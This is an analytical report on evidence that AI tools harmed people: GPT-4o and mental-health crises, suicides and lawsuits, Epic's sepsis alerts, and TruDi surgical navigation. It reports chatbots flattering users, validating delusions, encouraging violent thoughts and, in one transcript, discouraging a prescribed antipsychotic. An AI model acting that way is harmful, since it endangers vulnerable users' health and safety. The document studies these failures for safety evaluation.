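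These are OpenAI's own tests against its own standards, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The tests measure the model's answers, so they cannot show whether fewer users came to harm. They are better evidence of whether the model's versions differ, which work outside OpenAI also supports. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional premises.

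### Deaths to expect with no effect from the chatbot

The World Health Organization estimated the global suicide rate at 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021. Rounded to 9 and applied to 800 million users, it gives

800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 deaths a year,

or nearly 200 a day, even if ChatGPT has no effect on anyone.

The true figure could be well above or below this, because ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of people. Few are young children, who very rarely die by suicide. Users are also spread unevenly across countries, which have different suicide rates. At the 2022 American rate of 14.2 per 100,000, the expected number would be about 114,000. People who turn to a chatbot for support may also be at higher risk than other people. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* found more positive screens for suicide risk among users of a mental health chatbot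 than other studies had found in ordinary outpatient care. Many people use chatbots for support. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* gives estimates of roughly 25 to 50 per cent, depending on the survey.

A few dozen lawsuits therefore cannot show that suicide is more common among users than it would otherwise be, and neither can a distressing chat log. If one in ten of those 72,000 people mentioned suicide to ChatGPT in their last weeks, their families could find 7,200 such logs every year even if the chatbot had no effect.

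The base rate can just as easily hide a real effect. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide risk by 1 per cent, 720 more or fewer people would die by suicide each year. Nobody would notice either change among the more than 700,000 suicides worldwide each year.

But the base rate explains only the number of deaths, not why a chatbot encouraged someone to hurt themselves, if it did. Encouraging self-harm is a fault in itself, like the flattery of April 2025, and is reason enough to add a filter or retrain the model. The number of deaths matters more when deciding whether to withdraw the chatbot, because withdrawal also takes away whatever help it gives.

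### Confounding by existing illness

Mania can cause heavy chatbot use, because someone who is becoming manic may sleep very little, talk constantly and have grand ideas to discuss, and a chatbot is available at any hour. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it equally plausible that existing vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively and that this use then makes the illness worse.

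Heavy users of a chatbot can have far more mental health crises than light users even if the chatbot causes none of them. Suppose that 30 per cent of 10,000 heavy users have a serious mental illness, compared with 5 per cent of 10,000 light users. Suppose also that each year 2 per cent of the ill people and 0.1 per cent of the others go to hospital in a crisis, however much they chat. The heavy users would then have 67 crises a year (60 among the ill and 7 among the others), and the light users about 20 (10 and 9.5). The heavy users' rate would be more than three times as high.

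Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing ill people only with other ill people, if they know who was ill beforehand. They often don't, because a first episode of psychosis may begin months before the person sees a doctor. Even if someone was already ill, the chatbot may still have harmed them, because the illness may make the chatbot dangerous to them, as an allergy makes peanuts dangerous.

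### The evidence by type

Chat logs are the most direct evidence of what chatbots write to people in trouble. Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, and used a language model to label the messages with 28 codes. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. The chatbots showed signs of sycophancy in more than 80 per cent of theirs, and when users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. However, the participants volunteered because they felt harmed, and the researchers excluded logs with no evidence of delusions. The study therefore has no comparison group and cannot show how often equally sycophantic conversations end well. Logs quoted in legal complaints are also selective, because the plaintiffs' lawyers chose the passages.

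*Clinical case reports* add a diagnosis and a medical history. Shah and Morrin describe a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol and sleeping about five hours in six nights. He talked at length with GPT-4o, which affirmed his belief in a spiritual awakening and played down the possibility of mania, although it advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of his illness. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports psychosis in a 13-year-old girl with three months of heavy chatbot use, but she also had a low-grade fever, a racing heart and total insomnia. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, and these two have so many possible causes that neither can settle general causation.

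*Reviews of press coverage* include more cases but have less information about each. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) found 71 articles about 36 cases. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 articles with complete data, but only one of the 61 relied on police or medical records. Journalists are more likely to report deaths than milder distress, and they report the same death many times, so these figures reflect press coverage more than what happens to users.

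Surveys reach people whom neither doctors nor journalists have noticed. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that problematic use is associated with symptoms of mental illness. In a survey of 1,004 Chinese students, summarised in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026), chatbot users were more likely to have moderate to severe depression. The students answered only once, so the survey cannot show whether the depression or the chatbot use came first.

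*Health-record studies* start from a known number of patients. In Denmark, researchers searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have made them worse, most often by reinforcing delusions. They also found 32 who seemed to use chatbots constructively. The study does not document a direct causal relationship, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

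In a similar study at an American medical centre, Bergson and colleagues identified 28 patients out of 215,712 (0.013 per cent) whose psychosis a chatbot had apparently worsened. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI for ordinary purposes. This suggests that people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable, although doctors may simply ask new patients more questions about recent events.

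Bergson and colleagues also note that 24 of the 28 interactions entered the records after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. This is weak evidence against GPT-4o, because more than half of the study period came after its release and far more people were using chatbots by then. Both record studies can count only the patients whose doctors asked about chatbots and wrote down the answer, so the true number could be much higher.

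*Randomised trials* remove confounding, because chance decides who gets which chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, assigned 981 people to use GPT-4o for 28 days in one of nine combinations of format (text or voice) and conversation topic. People who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to chat, so this result is as open to confounding as a survey. The trial also cannot compare using GPT-4o with using no chatbot, because everyone had one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of chatting with the companion app Replika to an activity without a chatbot.

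In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. They created the different versions by altering the internal signals of a Llama model, and tested them on 3,534 British adults, 2,028 of whom chatted every weekday for four weeks. Versions that sought a relationship left people sadder when conversations ended than versions that avoided one, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

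Like the sycophancy experiments, these trials are far too small to detect rare harm. At a rate of 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, the expected number among 3,534 people in four weeks is about 0.02. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent rise in the suicide rate, researchers would need to follow about 37 million people for a year, half of them without the chatbot.

### Weighing the evidence as a whole

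The statistician Austin Bradford Hill faced a similar mixture of evidence about workplace diseases. In a 1965 lecture he proposed nine considerations for deciding whether an association is causal, and they are still useful for seeing where the chatbot evidence is strong.

Temporality, or whether the exposure came before the harm, is the only criterion a causal claim must meet. Time-stamped chat logs are excellent evidence of when the exposure happened, but there is no equally exact record of when an illness began. The case is also fairly good on plausibility (whether a known mechanism could produce the harm), since the sycophancy experiments show that chatbots can make people surer of themselves. *Folie à deux*, a rare psychiatric condition in which one person takes on another's delusion, is an analogy.

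The evidence is weaker on strength, meaning how much more common the harm is among the exposed, because nobody has published a reliable rate of suicide or psychosis for users and comparable non-users. Fang and colleagues' data show a biological gradient, with more harm at higher doses, but illness could produce the same pattern. When Kirk and colleagues randomised the dose, attachment peaked at a moderate dose. Reports from several countries are consistent, but they largely share the same weaknesses, so each new one adds less evidence than it seems to. Specificity is poor, because psychosis and suicide have many causes. The claim is coherent, meaning it does not conflict with other known facts, although national suicide figures are too coarse to reveal a small effect. The experiments measured only outcomes milder than suicide or psychosis.

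The evidence makes it plausible, perhaps probable, that chatbots make some existing delusions worse. There is much less evidence that they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Bergson and colleagues put only 3 of their 28 patients in that category and 18 in the category of existing symptoms made worse. It is unknown whether chatbots increase or reduce suicide overall, or by how much, because some users may have found help through a chatbot.

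Hill argued that slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, because a mistaken restriction would do little harm, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up things they enjoyed. His reasoning supports Character.AI's restriction more readily than it supports a general ban on chatbots.

### Judging a single case

Drug safety officers regularly have to decide whether a medicine harmed a particular patient. Many use the WHO-UMC scale, from the World Health Organization and its partner in Sweden, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. The table simplifies the scale's four main categories. Two others cover reports that need more data or that nobody can assess.

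| Category | Timing | Other explanations | After the drug stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Other illnesses and drugs cannot explain the event | The patient improves as expected; if necessary, the event returns when the drug restarts |
| Probable | Reasonable | Other causes are unlikely | The patient improves in a clinically reasonable way |
| Possible | Reasonable | Another illness or drug could also explain the event | Information may be missing or unclear |
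| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Other causes are plausible | No requirement |

Stopping a drug to see whether the patient improves is called *dechallenge*, and restarting it is called *rechallenge*. Both are informative because they compare the same person on and off the drug, so genes, history and personality stay the same.

Shah and Morrin's patient improved after his doctors barred him from ChatGPT. But he had also stopped taking drugs, started olanzapine (an antipsychotic) and begun to sleep, so the dechallenge is weak evidence about the effect of any one change. On the WHO-UMC scale, the chatbot would probably be a "possible" cause.

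Another case looks like a rechallenge. Abesadze and colleagues summarise a report about a 26-year-old woman who, after nights of intense conversation with GPT-4o, believed she was communicating with a dead relative. Her symptoms returned when she continued to use the chatbot after coming off her medication, but coming off the medication could explain a relapse by itself. She had also been short of sleep and taking a prescribed stimulant.

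On a strict reading of the scale, a suicide can never rank above "possible", however damning the chat log, because nobody can observe a recovery after a death. A low category for a suicide therefore reflects the limits of the method as much as any doubt about the chatbot's role.

Chat logs partly make up for this because they record how the exposure worked, and no such record exists for a drug. They are most useful for narrow questions. Shah and Morrin's patient refused olanzapine in the emergency department and said that ChatGPT's advice had influenced him, and the transcript shows ChatGPT discouraging him from taking the drug. The evidence that ChatGPT contributed to his refusal is much stronger than the evidence that it contributed to his mania. An operator can act on the narrower finding, for example by training the model not to argue against prescribed treatment.

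### The arguments in court

The lawsuits concern specific causation. Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. According to Legal Newsline, his estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him, and that the deaths "would not have occurred but for" his relationship with the chatbot. The estate also states in its complaint that he had been through a divorce and had struggled with alcohol. The plaintiffs do not need to show that ChatGPT was the only cause, but they must persuade a court that his illness would have taken a different course without it.

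In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death. It said that he had shown risk factors for suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use and got around the safeguards. The family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him to plan his death.

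Both sides rely on the same logs. If the system referred the user to help more than 100 times, its safeguards worked at least some of the time, but it also detected signs of danger more than 100 times and kept talking. The user's earlier risk factors make it more likely that he would have died anyway, but also that a harmful reply would have affected him.

No reported ruling in the Soelberg or Raine cases has settled any of this yet. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate because his mother's estate had a similar case in a California court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, partly because ChatGPT may have caused one of the deaths but not the other. The California court has grouped the mother's case with about a dozen others.

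In June 2026, CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covered a new suit by a mother who alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group, announced three more, which it expects to join the California proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died at 15. The complaint alleges that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The group also says that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If a court accepts these allegations, the most common alternative explanation, prior mental illness, becomes weaker but remains possible, since many people who die by suicide have no recorded history of it.

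### What the removal and return could have shown

In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from millions of people at once, then restored it for some of them but not for free users. This was a dechallenge followed by a rechallenge, and the free users could have served as a comparison group. OpenAI has published no analysis of either group's health afterwards.

Suppose OpenAI had counted signs of crisis per 100,000 users each week. In this invented example, the rate among paying users rises from 60 while GPT-4o is unavailable to 75 after it returns, and the rate among free users rises from 60 to 65 over the same weeks. The free users' rise of 5 reflects other causes, such as the start of the school year. Subtracting it from the paying users' rise of 15 leaves 10 that might be due to GPT-4o.

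The result would still have been hard to interpret. The removal lasted only days, and delusions built up over months may not fade in a week. Once GPT-4o returned, subscribers chose whether to go back to it, so OpenAI would have had to compare all subscribers with all free users to avoid new confounding. People may also reveal more to a warmer model, which would raise the count of crisis signs without making anyone more ill. A spike in distress straight after the removal could mean that GPT-4o had been helping people, or that they had become dependent on it.

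The retirement in February 2026 offered a better opportunity. OpenAI had already decided to remove the model, so it could have removed it from users in random order over three months. Comparing those who had lost GPT-4o with those still waiting would have been a randomised trial, and nobody would have received a model they had not already chosen. At the global rate, there would have been about 6 suicides a month among the 800,000 users, too few to analyse, but emergency visits, lost sleep and users' own reports of their wellbeing are much more common. To measure them, OpenAI would have needed consent and information from outside the chat. Morrin and colleagues propose such a system, in which people donate their transcripts and researchers link them to health records under strict privacy controls.

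### Users who said that losing the model harmed them

A staggered removal would also have tested the claims of GPT-4o's defenders, many of whom said they had lost a companion or a source of daily support. Like the early reports of harm from using the model, these accounts are people's descriptions of their own experience afterwards, with no comparison group, so an operator that takes one set seriously has to take the other seriously too.

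Kirk and colleagues' trial gives the defenders some support. Sadness at the end of conversations increased over the four weeks, most of all in the last one, when participants were about to lose daily access. These volunteers had chatted for five to ten minutes a day, so people who had relied on GPT-4o for a year could well have felt much worse. However, attachment grew even as participants felt less understood by the model, so missing a chatbot is not proof that it was doing any good.

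Either way, the distress caused by withdrawal belongs in the calculation of net harm, *H*, as part of the harm from the fallback. The amount of distress also depends on how the operator removes the model. Morrin and colleagues point out that imposed endings in psychotherapy are associated with poorer outcomes. They are writing about chatbots that abruptly refuse to continue a conversation, but the concern applies at least as much to removing a whole model. Users had no real warning in August 2025 and 15 days' warning in February 2026. OpenAI could have given them more at little cost, since it was going to keep running GPT-4o for its API customers.

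## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals already keep the kind of health records that OpenAI would have needed to study GPT-4o's users. They record when a patient's fever started, when a doctor ordered antibiotics and whether the patient survived. Yet these records have not shown whether one of the most widely used AI warning systems for sepsis has harmed patients. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off the system's alerts in April 2020 without knowing whether they had caused harm.

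### How the model scores patients

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 per cent increase in mortality. Early sepsis is also easy to mistake for other illnesses, so hospitals want early warning of it.

The Epic Sepsis Model comes with Epic Systems' electronic health record software, which more than half of American hospitals use. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record (MedCity News, 2021). Each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert. A lower cut-off catches more cases but produces more false alarms.

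Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from about 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, it identified sepsis from billing codes and dated each case from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan researcher, objected that such a model learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it, by which point an alert is of little use.

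### The switch-off in April 2020

The clinical AI committee at the University of Michigan Hospital decided to pause the alerts between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues attribute the problem to *dataset shift* in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it is later used on. The pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, since many of the new patients had a fever from a virus.

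The committee had the nurses' complaints and a good explanation for them. The letter includes no known case of patient harm and no measurement of the model's accuracy during those weeks. Singh co-wrote the letter and helped lead the main studies of the model at Michigan, so most of the published evidence about the decision comes from people close to it.

The nurses were right about the number of alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case. Alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Part of this rise came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left them with fewer and sicker patients. If none of the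 lost patients had been ones with alerts, the fall in patient numbers alone would have raised the share to about 14 per cent.

Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct. They point out that even correct alerts can disrupt an overstretched ward, and that hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis.

Rollback would have been useless here, because the change was in the patients rather than the software. Retraining would have required records of many Covid-19 patients with known outcomes, which no hospital had after four weeks. Pausing the alerts was quick and easy to undo, and the doctors and nurses who had been answering them could fall back on their own judgement.

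The alerts came back. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Michigan and three other health systems were all using the original model for live alerts before they adopted its successor. Michigan switched in November 2024. By then, its own researchers had published strong evidence that the original model worked badly even with ordinary patients.

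### What the first version caught and missed

That evidence came from a study by Andrew Wong and others in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. It covered more than 38,000 hospital stays by nearly 28,000 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the stays. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* gives the model's AUC (area under the curve) as 0.63. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so random guessing would get 0.5. Epic had told customers to expect at least 0.76.

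With a cut-off of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 33 per cent of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity). Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) adds that only 12 per cent of the patients with an alert had sepsis. The table converts the results into a count per 1,000 hospital stays. "On time" means that the patient received antibiotics no later than three hours after sepsis began. Some figures do not add up exactly because of rounding.

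| Patients per 1,000 stays | Antibiotics on time | Antibiotics late or never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, with an alert | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Sepsis, without an alert | 27 | 18 | 44 |
| No sepsis, with an alert | | | 159 |
| No sepsis, without an alert | | | 774 |

Clinicians treated about two-thirds of the sepsis patients on time, twice the share that the model flagged. The 5 patients in the top row who were treated late could have benefited most from the alerts, but staff would have had to check 181 patients to find them.

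Some summaries, including Jercich's, understate the model's performance by saying that it identified only 7 per cent of the patients whom clinicians had missed. It flagged 183 of these patients, which is 7 per cent of all 2,552 sepsis patients but about 21 per cent of the roughly 870 who were treated late.

Epic replied that the model was meant for patients like those 183, since it might have helped people "who otherwise might have been missed". It also argued that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off, suitable for a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. But a higher cut-off would also have increased the share of cases the model missed, which was already 67 per cent. The AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off. When a later study tested a higher cut-off and found the alerts less timely, Epic objected that this cut-off was several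 points above what most customers used, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*.

Epic had better evidence in studies of patient outcomes. It cited research at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4 per cent reduction in sepsis mortality. That study compared patients before and after the alerts began, so other improvements in care may explain some of the reduction. Epic (2021) also cited an independent study in which its warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. A model that ranks patients poorly may still help if it prompts staff to check on them sooner.

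Results elsewhere varied widely. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of only 14.7 per cent within a six-hour window at two county emergency departments in Texas.

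The most damaging result was that the model was much less accurate before treatment began. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test in which the first version was 87 per cent accurate when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. Accuracy fell to 62 per cent when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent when they counted only scores from before treatment. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and drugs, and those orders raise the score, so the score partly reflected what the doctor already suspected.

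### Why nobody can count the injured

A patient who develops sepsis without an alert is no worse off than in a hospital without a model, unless staff are less watchful because they saw no alert. If the hospital would otherwise use a better model, the missing alert matters only when clinicians also miss the case, would have acted on an alert, and would have helped the patient by acting earlier.

A rough calculation suggests that few deaths would meet these conditions. About 18 patients per 1,000 stays had neither an alert nor timely antibiotics. Suppose that 10 per cent of them die, which is close to the death rates for sepsis in the 2026 study, and that a better model would have brought their treatment forward by three hours. If each hour of earlier treatment reduces the risk of death by 4 per cent, the better model would prevent about 0.2 of the 1.8 deaths per 1,000 stays. In 5,000 stays,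 about one of nine deaths would be preventable, and it would be impossible to tell which one from the patients' charts.

The harm from false alarms is more spread out. If a nurse spends five minutes on each, the 159 false alarms in the table take up about 13 hours. Other patients wait longer for care during those hours, and staff are unlikely to connect a late dose of painkillers in one room with a false sepsis alert in another. Staff who have checked dozens of patients without sepsis may also respond more slowly to the next alert, which might be correct.

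Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that Epic's tool did not need review by the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, and that there was no central reporting of patients who received poor care because of faulty AI. The absence of known injuries in April 2020 was therefore very weak evidence that the alerts were safe.

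### The redesign and local training

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, and released it in 2022. The new version combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it. It also defines sepsis using Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires both a suspected infection and signs of organ failure, instead of billing codes. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

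STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that Epic had also begun recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it.

The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues is the largest independent test so far, covering 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had trained the model locally. The old version kept running silently, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the cut-off set to catch 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old version.

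These figures exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour of care, because the new version gives unreliable scores in that hour if the patient's blood count is not back yet. At Michigan this removed 30 per cent of the sepsis cases. If those patients count as missed, the model's sensitivity there falls from 60 to about 42 per cent.

The alerts also still burden staff, who would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, studies that evaluate the model once per patient make it look more useful than studies that evaluate every score.

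Local training seems to be worthwhile, but the study cannot show how much it contributed, because no site used the model without it. It also leaves each hospital with a slightly different model, so a fault at one is weaker evidence about the rest. The score that caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a cut-off copied from Emory would have missed far more patients at Michigan.

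Epic said that by August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version for live alerts, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reported that others had switched theirs off. Hospitals also use competing tools, including one called TREWS. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when they did not. However, staff may respond faster to some kinds of patients, so speed alone may not explain the difference. The 2026 study of Epic's new version was not designed to measure deaths.

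### How a working alert spoils the data

A sepsis model is meant to change patients' outcomes, which makes the records made once it is in use misleading. If an alert prompts treatment that prevents shock, the record shows an alert and no shock, which looks like a false alarm.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive a correction. Let *P*(*A*) be the share of patients with an alert and *P*(*D* | *A*) the share of those patients who go on to have the bad outcome. Let *CE* be the change in the overall rate of the outcome that the model causes, which is negative when the model prevents harm. The share of alerts that would have proved correct if nobody had acted on them is

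*P*(*D* | *A*) − *CE* / *P*(*A*).

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have an alert, that 40 of these would go into shock without extra treatment, and that the alerts prevent shock in 20 of the 40. Only 20 of the 100 alerts then look correct in the records. *CE* is −20 / 1,000, or −0.02, and the formula gives 0.2 + 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.4, which is the true share of correct alerts. A hospital that saw this share fall from 40 to 20 per cent after launch might withdraw a model whose alerts were preventing half of the shock cases among flagged patients.

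Ansari and colleagues demonstrated the effect using a published hospital model, by altering patient records as if clinicians had acted on its alerts. The model's measured accuracy dropped sharply, although its predictions had not changed. The correction requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works, which is hard to get from ordinary records because doctors give more treatment to sicker patients.

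Retraining on such records can make the model worse. The new model would learn that patients with the warning signs usually do well, and give them lower scores. Staff would then stop treating them early. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite danger with an invented example. A model gives a transplant patient with failing lungs a 9 per cent chance of survival, but the hospital reserves its artificial lung machine for people with at least 10 per cent. The patient dies without the machine. After retraining on such deaths, the model puts the next patient's chance at zero.

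The definition of sepsis adds a bias in the model's favour. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected when a doctor orders a culture and gives antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the alert is more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2026 study. They found that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring, but the earlier rates came from hospitals where the old version was already sending alerts. Any local training data from those years would have the same bias.

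The cleanest way to measure the alerts' effect is to withhold them from randomly chosen patients and compare outcomes. Ansari and colleagues note that this is ethically difficult once staff rely on the alerts. The hospitals in the 2026 study would not run both versions silently even temporarily, because their care depended on having one switched on. A hospital installing its first model can more easily run it silently before anyone sees the scores, as Finlayson and colleagues recommend for new settings.

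### Performance in place of injury

Michigan's committee paused the alerts on signs that the model had stopped working properly, without waiting for a measured loss of accuracy or an injured patient. This was a low threshold, but a reasonable one for a pause, because there was little to lose and the break-even probability was therefore low. By the pre-pandemic count, switching off the alerts put at most about 5 patients per 1,000 at risk of losing a useful warning, and it freed nurses' time in the worst month many of them had known.

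When a tool's only benefit comes from its predictions, poor performance is reason enough to stop using it, even without proof of harm. If a sepsis model cannot identify patients before their doctors do, its alerts take up time and give little benefit, so the hospital can turn them off without showing that they harmed a patient. The 53 per cent accuracy before treatment is evidence of this kind of failure. The accuracy over the whole stay was 87 per cent, and a hospital that monitored only that figure would have missed the problem and kept the alerts on.

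A sepsis model's measured accuracy can fall because of something other than the model, such as successful treatment or a change in record-keeping. In the *Supplement* to their letter, Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately after new billing codes and payment categories for sepsis were introduced in the United States. A model judged against billing codes would have seemed to miss many new cases, although the patients were the same as before. Before acting on a drop in accuracy, a hospital therefore needs to check whether its definition of sepsis, its coding or its treatment has changed.

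Performance can also decline too slowly for anyone to complain. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, it missed one more case and raised 7 more false alarms than it had on the earlier patients. No nurse would notice that change over nine years, whereas Michigan's nurses noticed the surge of 2020 because it took only a few weeks. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, states that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI tools they use.

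Restarting the alerts calls for stronger evidence than pausing them did, and the pause is a good time to collect it. If the software keeps calculating scores that nobody sees, the scores cannot influence treatment, and the hospital can compare them with patients' outcomes.

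## The TruDi surgical navigation system

The public evidence about TruDi, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, consists mainly of reports about operations that went wrong. Researchers could test the sepsis model more broadly, on the records of every patient, including those who never developed sepsis. The February 2026 Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found that reports about TruDi became much more frequent after machine learning was added to it in 2021. Neither Reuters nor the FDA's recall records give the number of operations that used TruDi.

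### How TruDi locates an instrument

The sinuses are close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. Surgeons reach them through the nostrils and cannot see what lies behind the next piece of bone, so many use a navigation system. The FDA's January 2020 clearance summary, which the consultancy Innolitics republishes, describes how TruDi works. An emitter pad generates a magnetic field that induces a current in a sensor at the tip of the instrument. The software uses this current to calculate the tip's position ten times a second, and shows it as an icon on a scan of the patient's head. Staff first have to match the scan to the patient's face, a step called registration. A tracker on the forehead corrects for head movement. A badly calibrated instrument, a poor match or a slipped tracker can each put the icon in the wrong place.

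The machine-learning function identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon has chosen. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, publicised the new features in October 2021.

Most of the people who reported injuries alleged that TruDi had shown an instrument in the wrong place. The machine-learning function, as described, does not calculate the instrument's position, but it could still contribute to an injury if it mislabelled an artery and the surgeon trusted the suggested path. The software release that introduced the function may also have changed other code.

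The manufacturer's own tests provide some evidence that tracking did not get worse in general. In simulated operations, the average error was 0.63 mm for the original system, 1.1 mm for the January 2020 version and 1.2 mm for version 3, which the FDA cleared in July 2023 (its summary is also on Innolitics). All three are within the specified limit of 2 mm, and most of the increase came before machine learning was added. But tests like these could easily miss a fault that affects only one type of instrument.

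### A ninefold rise in reports

TruDi had been on sale for about three years when its software changed. In that time, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since the change, it has received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which describe at least 10 people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. According to these reports, cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain, leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull, and two people had strokes after damage to a major artery.

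Reports rose from 8 in three years to 100 in four, or from 2.7 to 25 a year, an increase of about 9.4-fold. Reported injuries rose 7.5-fold, from 0.33 to 2.5 a year. Chance could account for part of this because there were so few early reports. If the reports are independent of each other, the 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of increases that fit the counts) is 4.6-fold to 22-fold for all reports, and just over 1-fold to more than 300-fold for injuries. Reports therefore almost certainly became more common, but there were too few reported injuries to tell how much injuries increased, if they did.

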